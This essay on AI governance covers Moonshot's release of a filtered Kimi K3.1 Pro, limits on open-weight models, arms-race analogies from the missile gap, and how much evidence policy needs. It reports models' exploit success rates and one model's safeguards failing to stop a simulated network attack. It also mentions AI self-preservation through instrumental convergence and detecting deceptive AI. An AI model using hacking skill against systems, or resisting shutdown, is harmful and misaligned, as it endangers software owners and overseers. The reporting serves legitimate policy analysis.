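In October 2026 Moonshot tried a compromise between publishing its full new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and withholding it. The model had become better at hacking during training, although the company hadn't intended this. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

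Moonshot then tested the two versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing. The version with the security material succeeded on 90.5 per cent of tasks and the filtered version on 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3 per cent, and DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

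The filter doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model can still exploit about four flaws out of five. An attacker might also restore some of the lost skill with extra training, as users of Evo did with viral data. Hacking may be especially hard to remove because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

The release looks more dangerous compared with Kimi K3 than with DeepSeek's model. Moonshot was about to give the public a much better hacking tool than Kimi K3, but it added little for criminals, who could already download DeepSeek's stronger model. The filter by itself does little to stop serious attackers, because they can choose the most dangerous model available. Filtering would achieve more if every open developer did it.

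Moonshot defends the release by saying that it aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also says that open models help more organisations to secure their own software, including neglected old systems. Staying behind closed models is a reasonable principle, but it lets the closed developers set the limit, because whenever they release a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can release a better one too.

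### When a restriction helps

For limits on open weights to reduce risk much, closed models have to be well ahead. If open models are already as dangerous, keeping another set of weights private prevents very little. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). In joint British and American tests that month, the open model Kimi K3 got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

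A gap of a few months between closed and open models is useful if defenders spend it using the stronger closed models to fix flaws. Patching was slow after the Mythos disclosure, which suggests many defenders would need longer. Restricting open weights would give them more time if it widened the gap.

Whether a ban would widen the gap depends on who else is releasing models. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so an American ban would leave the most dangerous ones available. Suppose, generously, that open models caused all of the 0.95 points of annual risk that AI adds in the forecasters' influenza scenario. A ban that delayed such a model by two months, until a foreign developer published an equivalent, would avert about 0.16 points once. If every country observed the ban, it would avert 0.95 points each year.

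China might yet restrict its own open-weight releases. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government hasn't decided how to balance the two. In October the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. It isn't clear whether the rules would cover a general-purpose model like Kimi. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) emphasises that developers lose control of a model once its weights are out, so any such restriction has to apply before publication.

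Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open models instead of leaving their development to China. These models could protect ordinary users and businesses from accidents and reduce their dependence on Chinese developers. They would do little to prevent deliberate misuse while people could still download more dangerous models.

The answer also depends on which risk matters most. Someone who mainly fears a permanent concentration of power has good reason to oppose a broad ban, because it would leave the best models with a few companies and the governments that supervise them. The case for restriction is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking. Defenders can use a hacking model to find flaws and fix them with software updates, but a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer to make and distribute. Most users would also miss detailed virology far less than good programming.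 A narrow limit on publishing models with dangerous biological skills would therefore keep most of the benefits of openness, and rival governments might agree on it more easily than on a ban on open weights.

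## How strong is the evidence behind these judgements?

Whether an export control, a pause or a ban on open weights reduces risk depends largely on how rivals respond, and there is little direct evidence about that. Changing one uncertain estimate can change the judgement of a measure from helpful to harmful.

### The break-even point

Suppose a measure cuts the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points if rivals carry on as before, but raises it by 5 points if they speed up. If p is the chance that they speed up, the expected change in risk is

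5p − 3(1 − p) = 8p − 3

which is zero when p is 37.5 per cent. An expert who puts the chance of a reaction at 30 per cent should support the measure, because it lowers the risk by 0.6 points on average. An expert who puts it at 45 per cent should oppose it, because it raises the risk by the same amount. Hardly anyone could justify choosing 30 over 45.

Starting from 30 per cent, the table changes one input at a time.

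| Disputed input | Range | Average change in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if rivals don't react | 2 to 4 points | +0.1 to −1.3 |
| Harm if rivals speed up | 4 to 6 points | −0.9 to −0.3 |
| Chance that rivals speed up | 10 to 60% | −2.2 to +1.8 |

The chance of a reaction matters most here only because its range is so wide. If experts also disagreed about whether the harm was 1 point or 15, the size of the harm would matter about as much.

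At 30 per cent, a government that knew in advance whether rivals would react would use the measure only when they wouldn't, and would lower the risk by 2.1 points on average. That is 1.5 points more than if it adopted the measure without knowing, so the information would lower the risk by more than twice as much as the measure alone.

### What would show that a rival reacted?

The timing of a rival's next move is easy to observe but is weak evidence that the rival is reacting. A company that releases a major model every three months has a one in three chance of releasing one in the month after a competitor's announcement, even if it ignores the announcement. If a company that did react would release one within the month 60 per cent of the time, seeing a release should raise a 30 per cent estimate of a reaction only to about 44 per cent. In the example above, though, even that small change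 would turn support into opposition.

Changes in spending are better evidence if they depart from an earlier plan, such as a sudden doubling of an order for chips. But AI spending has been rising quickly anyway, and outsiders seldom see the plans. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that there are so many statistics about AI competition, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that someone can support any story by selecting them carefully.

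The best evidence would be an internal document that records a decision to bring a training run forward and the reason for it. Companies keep such documents private, and their lawyers may prefer that nobody writes them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that uses an engineer's email about a possible design fault as an example of what can hurt a company in court. An email about skipping tests to beat a competitor would carry the same risk. Courts can force companies to hand over documents, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

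Even open archives may not settle the question. In 1967 the US Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, said that when either superpower built up its nuclear forces, the other necessarily reacted. Historians and strategists have argued about this ever since. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* concludes from declassified studies that history disproves the idea. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, considered such reactions a regular feature of the Cold War but acknowledged that the two sides didn't always match each other's moves. In Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), he also quotes a later Defense Secretary, Harold Brown, who said the Soviets built more weapons whether the United States built up or slowed down.

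### The missile gap

The best-known Cold War warning about arms racing is the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the former intelligence analyst Greg Thielmann compares American forecasts with what happened.

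| Forecast | Soviet missiles in 1960 |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, late 1957 | 500 |
| CIA, late 1957 | 100 |
| CIA, early 1960 (for the end of the year) | 36 |
| Actually deployed by the end of 1960 | 2 |

Thielmann gives several reasons for the error. Until January 1960, the estimates described how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, not how many it probably would. The Air Force, whose estimates were highest, stood to gain from a larger American missile programme. Democrats running against a Republican administration could also use alarming numbers in their campaigns. Khrushchev's boasts made the error worse.

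The error also lasted because nobody could prove that missiles weren't there. Day's *Of myths and missiles* explains that American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so Air Force generals could argue that large numbers of missiles were in the rest. A satellite mission settled the matter only in late 1961. More than a year earlier, according to a declassified US Department of Defense history, an intelligence group had found just one operational Soviet site. The official estimate at the time projected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

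Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser who had believed in the missile gap, later recalled that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four missiles. Day also gives four as the true number. But the declassified estimate from that September, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, putting the figure at about 50. Even after the evidence had greatly improved, the agencies still disagreed by a factor of two or more.

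*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) argues that the American rush to build missiles was unnecessary and hastened the arrival of a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. It makes a similar point about the atomic bomb, noting that Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, but accepts that American scientists were right to press ahead that year given what they knew.

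American forecasters also underestimated Soviet forces. According to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable, so the American build-up may have been more premature than pointless. Wohlstetter (1974) checked 51 later American forecasts of Soviet forces and found that the real number was above the middle of the forecast range in 49 of them. Whether governments seem to exaggerate or underestimate their rivals' strength therefore depends on whether one looks at the missile gap or at Wohlstetter's cases.

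### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have countless uses, rather than to a weapon such as a missile. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists other differences between AI and nuclear weapons that critics have raised. AI is digital and hard to detect, whereas satellites can photograph missiles. Private companies also do much of the research on AI, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

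Some of these differences make a mistaken race more likely. The Bulletin article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could easily fake an advance in AI and lead others to spend heavily on matching it. As in the 1950s, some groups also have an interest in promoting a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings.

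Other differences make the missile gap a poor guide. The Soviet Union had barely begun to deploy missiles, but Chinese and American companies are openly competing, and anyone can test the models they release. The uncertainty is how much a measure would speed these companies up. The comparison fits better for a secret government project to build superintelligence, because outsiders would not know whether it existed.

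Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where AI differs from nuclear technology, because it shows what is likely to fail. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. One study Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. On this account, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. China could raise the same objection to an American proposal to freeze AI while the United States is ahead.

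### Could safety work make things worse?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks that almost any work on AI safety could backfire. In a July 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin asked him whether a typical project might have a 51 per cent chance of helping and a 49 per cent chance of doing harm. Karnofsky thought the odds were even closer to 50–50.

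His main reason is that AI poses several dangers, and reducing one can increase another. Having fewer organisations control AI may make a misaligned system easier to contain, but it also makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Nearly every policy either concentrates control of AI or spreads it, so he thinks its chance of being harmful approaches 50 per cent. Giving a government new powers in case it needs them could also do harm, because nobody knows who will hold those powers later or what they will want.

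Technical work has similar problems. A method for detecting deceptive AI might distract people from a better one, or make them so confident that they take bigger risks. It might also help a malicious group keep control of its own AI. Karnofsky also worries that safety advocates might do harm by annoying the wrong person.

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* reports that Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 because of similar doubts. The same post paraphrases Karnofsky as seeing a 49 per cent chance that his actions make things worse, but leaves out that he was judging his work by its effects on everyone who will ever live. He thought odds of 60 to 40 were more reasonable for someone with narrower aims.

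Karnofsky also distinguished one person's project from the whole field, though without the figures used here. If 101 independent projects of equal size each have a 51 per cent chance of helping, the chance that most of them help is about 58 per cent. With 10,001 projects, it is about 98 per cent. This reasoning holds for independent projects, but governance measures aren't independent. If they all rest on the same mistaken belief about rivals, having more of them doesn't help.

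The case for acting anyway is that a slight advantage can matter a lot when the stakes are this high. A measure with a 51 per cent chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by 1 point lowers the risk by 0.02 points on average. With 8 billion people alive, that is 1.6 million expected lives saved. The argument's weakness is that nobody can reliably tell a 51 per cent chance from a 49 per cent one.

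A better argument is that people can often do more than guess. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* points out that experts can often give specific reasons why a project is unlikely to work. Doing nothing also has consequences, since companies will continue to build more powerful models. And a government can choose measures it can undo. If officials in the break-even example could spot a reaction and withdraw the measure quickly enough to limit the harm to 1 point instead of 5, the measure would be worth trying unless the chance of a reaction was above 75 per cent. This wouldn't work if the reaction itself was hard to undo, for example because a rival had already built new data centres.

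### How much proof should come first?

Casper and colleagues think governments can act on weak evidence if they choose the right kind of rule. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI (such as a ban on releasing certain models), from process rules, which govern how they do it (such as a duty to register those models). They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

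They propose 15 regulatory goals, which fall roughly into four groups:

- Governments set up institutes to study AI risks, and developers register their most capable models.
- Developers document each model's basic details and intended uses, their own and independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security, compute, and any shutdown procedures.
- Outsiders can check all this. The public sees redacted documents, courts can compare a developer's documents with its peers', developers report incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers.
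- Developers label AI-generated content.

By their count, the European Union had nine of these fully in place and five partly in place in February 2025. The United Kingdom and the United States each had one, a government AI institute. California has since added several through SB 53. Governor Newsom had earlier vetoed the stronger SB 1047, partly because he wanted rules based on empirical evidence, so his record roughly follows their advice.

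Casper and colleagues also argue that industries use demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They add that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a prominent call for high standards of proof, had 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that the article didn't disclose. This is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer by 1965, whereas there is no comparable evidence about AI catastrophes.

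The opposing worry is that a government will commit itself to a bad rule. The *Path* article asks for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on the risk from AGI because there is no past data to calibrate it. A law based on a poor guess could last for years. For example, a threshold for training compute might miss dangerous models once developers learn to train them with less compute, and companies that had paid to comply might defend the old rule against newcomers.

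The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The *Path* article also supports a registry, testing and incident reporting, but doesn't say what regulators should do about them. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether governments should make companies produce this evidence now.

They probably should, though Casper and colleagues make it sound too easy when they describe the drawback of registration as some unnecessary paperwork and call it practically negligible. A rule that made dangerous findings public could speed up rivals, as in Ding's model, although redaction would reduce that danger. Companies would also write much of the evidence themselves. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. A regulator therefore needs enough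 expert staff to question what it receives.

### What divides the experts

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe that range from 0 per cent (Yann LeCun) to almost 100 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50 per cent.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found two broad outlooks. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that people could always turn it off. The other expected advanced AI to act like an agent with a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

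Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

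This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23). People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. When Field gave respondents short passages to read, including warnings about AI, their views barely changed. About 10 per cent of the people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

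Disagreement about the overall danger may also matter less for rating measures than it seems. In the break-even example, someone who thinks AI is only a tenth as dangerous might expect a benefit of 0.3 points and a harm of 0.5. The measure would matter much less to them, but it would still become harmful at the same 37.5 per cent. Two experts can disagree about whether it helps or harms only if they disagree about rivals or about how the benefit compares with the harm.

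Experts disagree about whether AI companies want to slow down. Many think the companies would like to but can't do so alone. Karnofsky rejects this, because he thinks too many companies don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. If Anthropic withdrew, he expects that its competitors would celebrate and that progress would slow only slightly, with most of the slowdown coming from having fewer talented people working on capabilities. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, its president, so this view serves his interests. If he is right, competitors are already going about as fast as they can, so a rule that bound only one company would be unlikely to make the others speed up. But one company's restraint wouldn't persuade them to slow down either.
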